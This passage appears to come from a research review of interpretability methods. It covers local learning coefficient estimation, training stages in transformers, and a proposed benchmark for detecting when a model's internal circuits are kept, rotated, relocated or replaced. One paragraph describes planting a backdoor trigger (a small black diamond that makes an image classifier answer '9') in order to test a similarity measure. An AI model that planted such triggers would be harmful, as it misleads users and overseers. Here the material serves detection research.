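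Nobody can compute this volume directly for a network with millions of weights. Researchers instead use an estimator that Lau and colleagues introduced. It draws random weights w near the trained weights w*, with probability proportional to

exp(−nβℓ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where ℓ is the loss and n is the number of training examples. β sets how strongly the draws favor low loss, and γ keeps them close to w*. The estimate is

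nβ × (average ℓ(w) − ℓ(w*)).

The one-weight examples, with γ left out, show why this works. If the loss is w², the draws form a bell curve with variance 1/(2nβ), so the average loss is 1/(2nβ) and the estimate is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the average loss is 1/(4nβ) and the estimate is 1/4.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) produces the draws. It starts at w* and repeats the step

w ← w − (η/2)[nβ∇ℓ(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √η·ξ,

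where ∇ℓ is the gradient on a random batch of examples and ξ is new random noise. The gradient pulls the weights toward lower loss, γ pulls them back toward the checkpoint, and the noise makes them explore.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) use this estimator to divide transformer training into stages and explain how to choose its settings. The step size η must be large enough for the estimate to settle within a run of the sampler, but small enough that the estimate doesn't diverge. γ should be as small as possible without letting the sampler move to a region of lower loss. The usual choice for β is 1/log n, but with a large n this requires very small steps, so they set nβ to m/log m, where m is the batch size. With batches of 100, nβ is about 22. Settings that work at the end of training can fail earlier, so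 they also tested theirs on earlier checkpoints.

In theory, the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and most checkpoints are not at one. Suppose the loss is ½(w − 0.5)² and the checkpoint is at w = 0, where the loss is 0.125. With nβ = 20 and no pull toward the checkpoint, the sampler moves to the minimum, where its average loss is 0.025. The estimate is then 20 × (0.025 − 0.125) = −2, although the true coefficient at the minimum is 1/2. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training by making the pull toward the checkpoint (γ) strong enough, but they say nobody has yet explained why the estimator works away from minima.

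### From a curve to stages

One method finds stage boundaries by fitting a smooth curve to estimates of the local learning coefficient and computing the curve's slope against the logarithm of the training step. A boundary is a point where the slope is zero, such as a peak or a trough. A rising curve may also flatten without becoming level, so the method accepts the flattest point if its slope is below a chosen tolerance. The boundaries therefore depend on that tolerance, the amount of smoothing, the spacing of the checkpoints and the use of a logarithmic scale.

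The reason for looking at flat points comes from singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that defines the LLC. It describes Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates it as data arrive. After n examples, the probability concentrates around the solution with the lowest value of approximately

nℓ + λ log n.

Suppose a simple solution has loss 0.50 and an LLC of 10, while a complex one has loss 0.45 and an LLC of 40. Under Bayesian inference on n examples, the complex solution becomes more probable once 0.05n exceeds 30 log n, at about 5,100 examples. The LLC would then jump from 10 to 40, with flat stretches before and after. Ordinary training is not Bayesian inference, though, and Hoogland and colleagues use the theory only as an analogy.

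### Stages in two small transformers

Their language model had two layers of attention heads, no MLPs and about 3 million weights. Its LLC curve gave five stages:

| Steps | What changed | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which token usually follows the current one | Distance from the actual frequencies of token pairs |
| 900 to 6,500 | It began to use token positions and learned common sequences of three or four tokens | Loss after removing position information; loss on common sequences |
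| 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token began to form | Attention to the previous token in random text |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model began to make better use of earlier text | Attention back to the first copy of a repeated token; loss at token 500 minus loss at token 50 |
| After 17,000 | Nothing significant found | |

The first four stages also appeared in runs with other random seeds, five runs in all. In three of the five, the last stage split into further stages.

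The stages match the mechanisms only loosely. Attention to the previous token kept rising through the third and fourth stages. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to read from and write to shared directions in the second stage, before their attention patterns changed. The LLC fell in the third stage, so by this measure the model became simpler while it was building a new mechanism. The researchers can't fully explain this. They searched for changes after finding the boundaries, so a stronger test would check whether boundaries placed elsewhere match the same measures less well.

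The second model, with about 50,000 weights, learned linear regression from examples in its input. Each input lists pairs (x, y), where y = t·x plus noise and t is a hidden vector that changes between inputs. The model has to predict y for a new x. In the first stage it learned to ignore the examples and predict values near zero, which is the best guess without them, and in the second it learned to use them.

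In the next two stages, from step 40,000 to step 320,000, the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Meanwhile, many weights in its final rescaling operation went to zero and the LLC fell. Hoogland and colleagues suspect these zeroed weights explain part of the fall, because they make the output insensitive to many other weights. They found no significant change in the fifth stage. For comparison, they tracked the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues, which showed only one of the four boundaries.

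A test on typical inputs would miss this sort of change. The LLC curve showed when to look for it, but the researchers still needed the test with large inputs to find out what had happened.

### When one known solution replaces another

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied the same regression problem with a fixed set of M hidden vectors. A model can solve this version in two ways. Ridge regression works for any hidden vector and estimates it as

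(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY,

where X and Y hold the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. The other method memorizes the M vectors and averages them, giving each a weight proportional to

exp(−E/(2σ²)),

where E is that vector's total squared error on the examples. With σ² = 0.125 and two memorized vectors whose errors are 0.25 and 1, the first gets 95 percent of the weight. This method is more accurate on the M training vectors but fails on new ones.

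With M between 16 and 128, the models first approximated ridge regression and then switched to memorizing. Their error on new vectors fell and later rose again. This is a case of one algorithm replacing another in which researchers can write down both. With M of 362 or more, the models kept approximating ridge regression until training ended.

Carroll and colleagues explain the temporary ridge phase by the tradeoff between loss and complexity. Memorizing more vectors should take a more complex solution, so training would reach the simpler ridge solution first. The LLC estimates partly support this. In fully trained models that memorize, the LLC rose with M and passed ridge regression's LLC at about the values of M where the temporary ridge phase began to appear. But it stopped rising above M = 32, which they didn't expect. The theory also predicts that models should always switch to memorizing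 eventually, so it doesn't explain why those with a large M never did.

The study provides little evidence that an LLC curve can locate such a switch. Its main LLC results come from the end of training, and the researchers tracked the switch by comparing the models' outputs with those of the two known methods.

### Stages in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of right answers for computing a loss. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) replace the loss with regret, the difference between the best achievable average reward and the agent's own. When the data includes episodes from earlier versions of the agent, they estimate the current agent's regret by weighting each episode by the probability that the current agent would act that way, divided by the probability that the earlier version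 would. They prove that the same tradeoff between accuracy and complexity holds for a Bayesian version of reinforcement learning, and predict that ordinary training will move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret.

They tested this with an agent that searches for cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. At first, the agent moved up or left with equal probability. Later it headed for the top-left region and passed through the cheese on the way if it could. In the final phase it went straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret dropped sharply and the local learning coefficient rose sharply.

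The agents from the last two phases both find the cheese when it is in the top-left corner, so a test with only such episodes could miss the difference between them. But regret across all episodes did show the change, so the LLC wasn't needed to locate the transitions in this example. The theory could matter for post-training, where reinforcement learning helps shape dispositions, but results from a small grid are weak evidence about language models.

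### A model with a billion weights

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (November 2026) applies the method to all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B, using the task of closing nested brackets of two or four types. The researchers estimated the LLC for the whole model, for each layer, and for each of the model's 144 components (128 heads and 16 MLPs).

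The whole-model curve was nearly a mirror image of the loss on the task, with a correlation of about −0.99. This seems to be because the sampler moved too far. By the end of a typical sampling run, the weights had moved by almost five times their typical size. At the final checkpoint, the loss on closing brackets was 1.38, but it averaged 10.56 over the sampled weights, close to the 10.83 that would come from guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens. If the loss after sampling is about the same at every checkpoint, the estimate is roughly a constant minus the checkpoint's own loss and contains no further information. This explanation fits the run as a whole well, but much less well after step 2,000, so the later part of the curve may contain more information.

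Standard settings did not solve the problem. With γ = 100, every sampling run still ended outside the region where the model's predictions stay nearly the same. Most of the estimates were also negative, because the gradient steps had in effect trained the model further on the batch. Raising γ to a million kept the weights close to the checkpoint, but then the loss hardly affected the samples, which were little more than random noise around it.

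These results don't show that the curves from the small transformers have the same fault, but agreement between random seeds can't rule it out, because a sampler that moves too far in every run would also produce similar curves. Researchers should therefore report how far the sampled weights moved and how much the predictions changed.

### Would the curve register a rebuilt behavior?

In principle, the LLC can reveal changes that the loss does not. In grokking, for example, the general method is simpler than the memorized answers it replaces, so a fall in the LLC could mark the replacement even while training accuracy stays the same.

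However, the LLC can miss a change of implementation completely. Suppose training swaps the roles of two heads in the same layer. The new weights are the old ones in a different order, so the volume of nearby low-loss weights and the LLC stay the same. An exact rotation of the residual stream doesn't change the LLC either. More generally, any two solutions of equal complexity have the same LLC, even if they use different algorithms. The LLC might temporarily rise or fall while training moves between two such solutions, but only if the model passes through a state of higher or lower complexity, and researchers will only see this if they have a checkpoint from that time.

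A boundary also doesn't identify which behavior changed, because the coefficient depends on the whole model and its loss on all its training text. In pythia-1b, another head took over carrying a subject's number to the verb over tens of thousands of steps. The model was learning many other things during those steps, any of which could have produced a boundary. A small circuit may also affect the total loss too little to show up. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as learning to use earlier text, to be visible in the curve.

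### Restricting the coefficient to a component

Refined LLCs, which George Wang and others introduced in 2025, address this problem by restricting the measurement. Researchers can vary the weights of one head while keeping the rest of the network fixed, or compute the loss only on a chosen kind of text. To study refusal, for example, they could use only refusals of harmful requests.

Measuring the LLC of one component at a time can miss a pair of redundant heads, just as ablating one at a time can. Suppose two weights a and b, both equal to 1, produce the output a + b − ab. Setting either to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero changes it to 0. Changing either weight alone has no effect, so each has an LLC of zero, but the two together have an LLC of 1/2.

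To keep its measurements local, the Pythia-1B study used small random changes to one component at a time and accepted only those that left the predictions nearly intact. For the quadratic part of the loss, the estimate is

½ Σ sμᵢ/(1 + sμᵢ),

where μᵢ is the curvature in direction i and s combines β with the size of the changes. A direction with sμᵢ = 99 adds 0.495, close to a half, while one with sμᵢ = 0.01 adds only 0.005. The estimate thus roughly counts the directions that curve sharply enough, and s sets the cutoff. As s rose from 10,000 to a million, the count grew about fourfold for every tenfold increase and never leveled off. So there was no single value that researchers could report as the component's LLC.

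Effects beyond curvature made up only about 0.03 percent of the estimate at s = 10,000. The LLC's theoretical advantage over the Hessian therefore hardly matters where the measurement is reliable, though the estimate still depends on many curvatures besides the largest.

The study also compared these local measures with a bracket circuit that the researchers had traced by intervention. At the end of training, the components' LLC estimates had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the damage from removing them, but only 0.16 for brackets in natural text.

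The comparison across checkpoints is more relevant to tracking. After adjustment for the loss and other trends, changes in a component's total curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its ablation effect. The correlation was still 0.50 when the researchers replaced the component's own ablation effect with the median across all components, so total curvature mostly followed a trend shared by the whole model. The count of sharply curved directions was more specific to each component, but its changes had a median correlation of only 0.09 with ablation effects inside the circuit, where it mattered most, compared with 0.47 outside it.

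The researchers attribute this to components in the circuit growing stronger along directions that the data already constrained. For example, suppose a component's output is sw, with w = 1, and the error is half the squared change in output. The LLC is 1/2 for any nonzero s, but removing the component raises the error by s²/2, which can be large or tiny.

### Heads whose contributions change

Three heads in layer 7 show what the geometric measures leave out. The table shows how much removing each head reduces the model's preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one, in the task with two types of bracket. A positive number means the head was helping, and a negative number means the model did better without it.

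| Head | Step 1,000 | Step 3,000 | Step 5,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L7H4 | 0.280 | −0.139 | 0.111 | −0.242 | −0.053 |
| L7H5 | −0.014 | 0.244 | 0.137 | −0.080 | −0.027 |
| L7H2 | −0.014 | 0.205 | 0.279 | 0.123 | 0.219 |

L7H4 helped most at first, and L7H2 was the only head still helping at the end. Curvature can't show a head going from helping to hurting, since it only measures how much the predictions depend on the head. In the task with four types of bracket, L7H4's total curvature rose from 0.023 at step 8,000 to 0.031 at step 32,000, when the head was hurting performance on the simpler task.

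The eight heads of the first layer changed between step 32,000 and the end of training, while the model's preference for the right bracket stayed about the same (3.55 and 3.54). At step 32,000, removing all eight heads lowered this preference by 2.80, but the effects of removing them one at a time added up to only 0.08, so the model could do without any single head. By the end of training, removing all eight lowered it by 1.56, and the separate effects added up to 1.33, most of the total.

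The LLC estimate for the group more than doubled over the same period, from 1.80 to 3.90. The geometric measures alone would not have singled out the first-layer heads as the site of the reorganization, however, because total curvature rose throughout the model late in training. It rose 2.2-fold for these eight heads together, and between 2.2- and 2.8-fold for each of seven randomly chosen components outside the circuit.

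## How can a tracking method be tested against a known answer?

Suppose a crosscoder feature vanishes between two Pythia checkpoints, but a probe can still decode the same information from both. There is no known answer to check either result against, because the only descriptions of what happened inside the model come from methods like these. Agreement between two methods helps only if they don't share a source of error, and a sparsity penalty, for example, can distort the results of both SAEs and crosscoders.

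*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: breaking a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. For the third step, researchers can build networks whose mechanism they already know. Wilam followed the same idea by injecting settlings into the measured curves. Because this left the network unchanged, it tested the detection rule but not the measurements.

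### Writing a program into the weights

*Tracr* (2023) introduces a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One such program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For "x a x", the fractions are 1, 1/2 and 2/3. In the compiled network, an MLP marks every x with a 1, and an attention head that attends equally to all positions so far averages the marks. Researchers therefore know what each part does without analyzing the network.

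Networks compiled with Tracr are unrealistic. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of their weights and activations are zero and that no two features share a direction. A method could do well on such a network just by looking for nonzero values. *Tracr* acknowledges that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

### Training a network to use a chosen circuit

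*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes interchange intervention training, a way to train a network to implement a chosen mechanism. Researchers write a program and assign each of its variables to a part of the network. For subject-verb agreement, they might assign the variable for the subject's number to a particular attention head. They patch that head's activation from "The keys to the cabinet" into a run on "The key to the cabinet". The program outputs "are" when its variable is swapped in the same way, so they train the patched network toward "are" as well.

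This doesn't stop other parts of the network from interfering. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, the part assigned to 3x holds that value, and two other parts hold x and −x, which cancel. The network is always right, and swapping the assigned part always has the predicted effect. But swapping only the part that holds x changes the answer, so a circuit search would correctly report a component that the program doesn't contain.

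Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, for which they swap the activations of unassigned parts and train the network to give the same correct answer as before. With this stricter version, they built 86 small transformers, 85 from Tracr programs and one for the task about who receives a drink. They trained the main 16 until every swap on held-out inputs changed the output, or left it unchanged, as intended.

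The weights of these networks are distributed much more like those of ordinarily trained networks than Tracr's are. Gupta and colleagues also removed the components that a circuit-search method had rejected, at a range of cutoffs. In 11 randomly chosen tasks, the networks' remaining accuracy was closer to that of ordinary networks than Tracr's was. But each network performs only one task and has too few features for them to overlap much. Its unassigned parts are also trained to be irrelevant only on that task's inputs.

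### Small tasks with understood solutions

A third option is to train a small network normally on a task whose solutions researchers have worked out. In-context linear regression has two solutions with known formulas, and nested brackets have variables that researchers can calculate from the string. The network's circuits are natural because nobody dictated them, but researchers have to discover the answer afterward. Sharkey and colleagues note, for example, that researchers understood the network's trigonometric (Fourier) method for modular addition only in retrospect.

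Even on an understood task, researchers have to check which algorithm each run learned. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) trained two-layer transformers that differed in their initial weights. Some sorted without using the second attention layer, so removing it did not make them sort worse. Others needed both layers, and only these could sort much longer lists than they had trained on. The two algorithms would make good start and end points for a test in which one replaces the other during training, but they come from separate runs.

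### Deciding whether two networks share an interpretation

Researchers can also use known mechanisms to test methods that compare whole networks. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks run the same algorithm, without first identifying that algorithm. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the behavior, then check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variants or to those of the other network, allowing for any linear map between them.

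Let s be the number of times that a network is at least as close to its own variant, over n rounds with one comparison in each direction. The score, called congruity, is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the algorithms differ, each network should always be closer to its own variant, so s = 2n and the score is 0. If the algorithms are the same, each network should be closer to its own variant half the time, so s = n and the score is 1.

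Sun and Toneva tested this with the task of checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting. They compiled each into a transformer and used InterpBench's technique to train 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96 percent accurate, so their answers hardly distinguished them. Congruity was high between networks with the same program. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

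They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the drink task, for which earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. But congruity between two different tasks in GPT-2, predicting the next word and naming parts of speech, was 0.48, higher than between two different ways of sorting. A score of 0.4 or 0.5 therefore has no fixed meaning. Anyone applying the method to checkpoints would need reference scores from the same task. For GPT-2 and Pythia, the method also relied on circuits that other researchers had found.

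### Reorganizing a circuit on purpose

None of these networks has a known history. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, come closer, because they changed a learned circuit at a chosen time. Their network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons and learns addition modulo 31. After ordinary training, much of the first layer is nearly idle. They measure this from the strength aⱼ of each neuron's outgoing weights:

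participation = (Σ aⱼ)² / (n Σ aⱼ²),

where n is the number of neurons. With strengths 1, 1, 0 and 0, participation is 4/(4 × 2) = 0.5, which corresponds to two working neurons out of four.

Once the network had mastered addition, the researchers switched the learning rule. In ordinary training, some neurons receive much larger gradients than others. The new rule rescales each first-layer neuron's gradient to the same length without changing its direction. Participation rose from 0.60 to above 0.95 within 300 passes through the data and then to 0.99, while accuracy on new sums stayed above 98 percent. A copy that continued under the old rule stayed at 0.60, so extra training alone doesn't explain the change.

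Outgoing weights could grow without doing anything useful, so Sager and colleagues also measured how evenly the effects of removing single neurons were spread. This measure of participation rose from 0.40 to 0.72. Networks trained with either rule use the same Fourier-based algorithm, so the switch is best described as a partial relocation, in which idle neurons begin to contribute to the computation and the existing ones contribute a smaller share. A tracking method that reported a new algorithm would be wrong, and so would one that reported any change in the control. The study was designed to explain circuit size, so it is not yet known how well probes, SAEs or crosscoders would perform on this example.

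### Are there benchmarks with a known change?

Most benchmarks with known circuits, including InterpBench and AgenticInterpBench, test a single snapshot. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds AgenticInterpBench from InterpBench. In each task, an AI agent receives one of 84 circuits and has to explain what each component does. No public benchmark seems to take one behavior through known changes in its implementation and score methods on recovering those changes.

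In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to this kind of test. They trained a network on images of the digits 0 to 4, added the other digits one at a time, then removed the 9 and brought it back. As a control, one stage kept all ten digits and only restarted the learning rate. Their measure uses only the weights to compare the functions that two networks compute. For the output "9", it separated the stages trained without that digit from those trained with it, and it did not detect a change at the control stage.

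They also planted a backdoor, training the network to answer "9" whenever an image had a small black diamond in the corner. This worked on 96 percent of such images, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81 percent. To score each measure, they subtracted the similarity between the periods before and after the backdoor from the average similarity within each period. Comparing outputs on clean images scored 0.09, while their measure scored 0.24 for the whole network and 0.43 for the output "9".

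But the measure is designed not to depend on how a network implements its function. It equals 1 whenever two networks compute the same function up to a scale factor, so it does not change if the representation is rotated or relocated, or if a new algorithm gives the same output for every input. It also requires networks built from multiplications, which rules out standard transformers.

### A test through the four cases

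A benchmark for tracking should change one thing at a time. Checking lists for duplicates is a suitable task because a sorting program and a counting program give the same answer on every list, so the algorithm can change while the behavior stays the same. If each list has five numbers drawn from the same five values, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible lists, and researchers could confirm the behavior on all of them. Only 120 of these lists have no duplicates, so a network that always reported a duplicate would be right 96 percent of the time. Researchers would therefore have to score accuracy separately for lists with and without duplicates.

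The test would start by training a network to do its sorting in chosen components, using the stricter form of interchange intervention training. The network should also learn an unrelated task, such as comparing the first number with the last, to supply neutral inputs for fitting alignment maps. Training would then split into four branches from a single checkpoint.

In the **kept** branch, training continues with the same program in the same components. A penalty holds the activations near their old values, because the coordinates could otherwise drift.

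The **rotated** branch is a copy of the kept branch in which the residual stream is rotated a little further at each checkpoint, and every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream is adjusted to compensate. The outputs stay the same as long as the network's rescaling steps treat all coordinates alike.

In the **relocated** branch, the work moves to an empty head in the same layer. If the old head adds a vector a to the stream, researchers can copy it into the empty one and scale the two outputs by 1 − t and t. Together they add

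(1 − t)a + ta = a,

so the model's behavior stays exactly constant as t goes from 0 to 1. A less artificial version would reassign the step to another head and let training move it.

In the **replaced** branch, the training target switches from the sorting program to the counting program in the same components. Accuracy could dip during the switch, so researchers would have to exclude runs where it does and report how many.

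### What each instrument should show

Nobody has run this test, so the table gives predictions based on how the instruments work. It compares checkpoints from before and after each change. The probes and the steering direction target the list's third-smallest number, which the sorting program represents and the counting program doesn't need.

| Instrument | Kept | Rotated | Relocated | Replaced | Cannot distinguish |
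|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Same | Same | Same | Same | Any of the four |
| Frozen probe or steering direction | Works | Fails | Works | Fails | Kept from relocated; rotated from replaced |
| Refitted probe | Works | Works | Works | Falls | Kept, rotated and relocated |
| Frozen probe after a Procrustes map fitted on the second task | Works | Works | Works | Fails | Kept, rotated and relocated |
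| Stitching with a layer trained on the task | Works | Works | Works | May work | Possibly any of the four |
| Separate SAEs, matched by activation | Usual share match | Usual share match | Usual share match | Fewer match | Kept, rotated and relocated |
| Crosscoder | Same features | Same features, directions turn | Same features | Some vanish, others appear | Kept from relocated |
| Ablating the original head | Damage | Damage | No damage | Damage | Kept, rotated and replaced |
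| Local learning coefficient | Same | Same | Same | Changes if complexity differs | Kept, rotated and relocated; sometimes all four |
| Congruity | High | High | High | Low | Kept, rotated and relocated |

A frozen probe, a refitted probe and an ablation together separate all four cases, though no single row does. For example, if both probes work and ablating the old head does no damage, the step has relocated. If the frozen probe fails but the refitted one works, and the ablation again does no damage, the step has both relocated and rotated. The three tests can't distinguish a replacement from a replacement combined with a rotation.

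These predictions are for a clean network. A refitted probe might still read the third-smallest number after the switch to counting, because the counts determine that number. If the new head wrote in a different direction, the frozen probe would fail, as it would after a rotation. A backup head could make ablation harmless even though nothing had moved. The benchmark would be most useful for showing how often such complications disrupt the expected pattern.

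### Error rates, spacing and seeds

A method raises a false alarm when it reports a change in a kept branch, and it misses a change when it reports none in a changed branch. Researchers also need to record how often it identifies the wrong kind of change, such as reporting a replacement when the step only relocated the representation. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) counts a "false positive" when a method finds no causally relevant feature in a fine-tuned model, which is a miss under these definitions. A separate test on models with no meaningful difference comes closer to measuring false alarms.

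False alarms also add up over a run. *Empirical Transfer Operators and Finite-Sample Change Detection for Noisy Expanding Interval Maps* (2026) distinguishes the false-alarm rate per comparison from the chance of at least one false alarm in the whole series. The second is what matters to someone following a model through training. With 20 independent comparisons and a 5 percent false-alarm rate for each, it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

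A few seeds cannot establish a low rate. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) split training runs of a small Qwen3 model into healthy branches and branches with a known fault, such as duplicated data. The detector found every fault within 60 steps. It also raised an alarm on the healthy branch in all three tests, because healthy seeds differed from one another by more than the noise within a seed. In general, if n independent runs produce no false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as

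1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at 95 percent confidence. That is 63 percent for three runs and just under 5 percent for 60. Four branches from each of 60 seeds would make 240 runs. InterpBench networks usually take 1 to 8 hours each on one GPU, so the cost would be manageable.

The cutoff for an alarm should come from a separate set of runs. It is safer to base it on a high percentile of the chance scores than on the largest score. In Xu's search for induction heads, the 99th percentile of chance scores stayed between 1.45 and 2.08 over about 140,000 steps of training, while the maximum ranged from 7 to 767.

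The training step at which the change occurs should vary too. In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) froze layers, pruned weights or cut the learning rate in small image classifiers at known steps, then tried to detect these interventions from the overall size of the weights. When the intervention always came at the same step, a complexity measure and the plain average change per step each missed only one strong intervention and raised no false alarms. When the step varied, the plain average still caught every change without a false alarm, but the complexity measure missed some and raised alarms in unchanged runs. Tests should therefore also require a new tracking method to outperform a simple one.

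Checkpoint spacing limits what any method can find. If a handover takes 2,000 steps and checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, only one or two fall inside it. Researchers could save ten or more checkpoints during each change, then repeat the analysis using only every second checkpoint, then every fifth, then every tenth, to find the spacing at which each method starts to fail. They should also vary how long the change takes, since a method may detect a sudden switch but not a slow one.

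Finally, the kept branches need some harmless disturbances, such as a restarted learning rate. Without them, a detector that reacts to any disturbance could pass the test. In a synthetic network, Liu and Chen set several detectors to catch 90 percent of the harmful changes in activations. The detectors that measured distance from normal activations also flagged 93 to 100 percent of the harmless changes.

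### From small models to large ones

Failure on a constructed network is more informative than success, at least if the network isn't too unnatural. A method that can't recover a known change in a clean network with one or two tasks is unlikely to recover one in a language model, where thousands of features overlap and backup mechanisms are common. Success shows only that the method can work under good conditions.

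Settings that work on one model may not work on another either. Karlov and Kravatskiy applied the cutoff from their small classifier to a larger one, ResNet-18. The cutoff detected every run with frozen layers but missed the pruning and the cuts in the learning rate. Standard settings for estimating the local learning coefficient also failed in Pythia-1B.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, offer an intermediate step. They trained five-layer models on simple children's stories and allowed only a few neurons per layer, eight in the main model, to be active at a time. Most neurons then have a recognizable meaning and can serve as the true features. Even with the right number of features, an SAE recovered the neurons' output directions with an average cosine similarity of only 0.465, which is a reason for caution about SAEs on harder models. A transcoder, which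 learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, reached 0.709. The team released checkpoints from every tenth of training, but the same position in the network can hold unrelated neurons at different times, because training periodically reset neurons that were almost never active.

Researchers can also rebuild circuits in real language models. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, repeatedly cut the least important connections for a behavior and trained a small correction to restore the original outputs through the remaining connections. Each cut had to leave accuracy on the behavior and prediction of other text nearly intact. The resulting circuits were smaller than those found in the unmodified model in 30 of 32 cases, across four behaviors, including agreement, and eight models with up to 4 billion weights. The end point is only partly known, because the small circuit is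 sufficient but the model may still use other connections when they are not cut.

Nobody has a short program to compile or impose for a disposition such as refusal, so researchers can't yet build a known replacement. They could still build the rotated and relocated cases, which don't require knowing how the model refuses. For example, they could rotate the residual stream of a finished chat model, or copy one of its heads into an empty one and shift the output to the copy. The model's answers would stay the same apart from rounding errors, and the researchers would know exactly what had changed.
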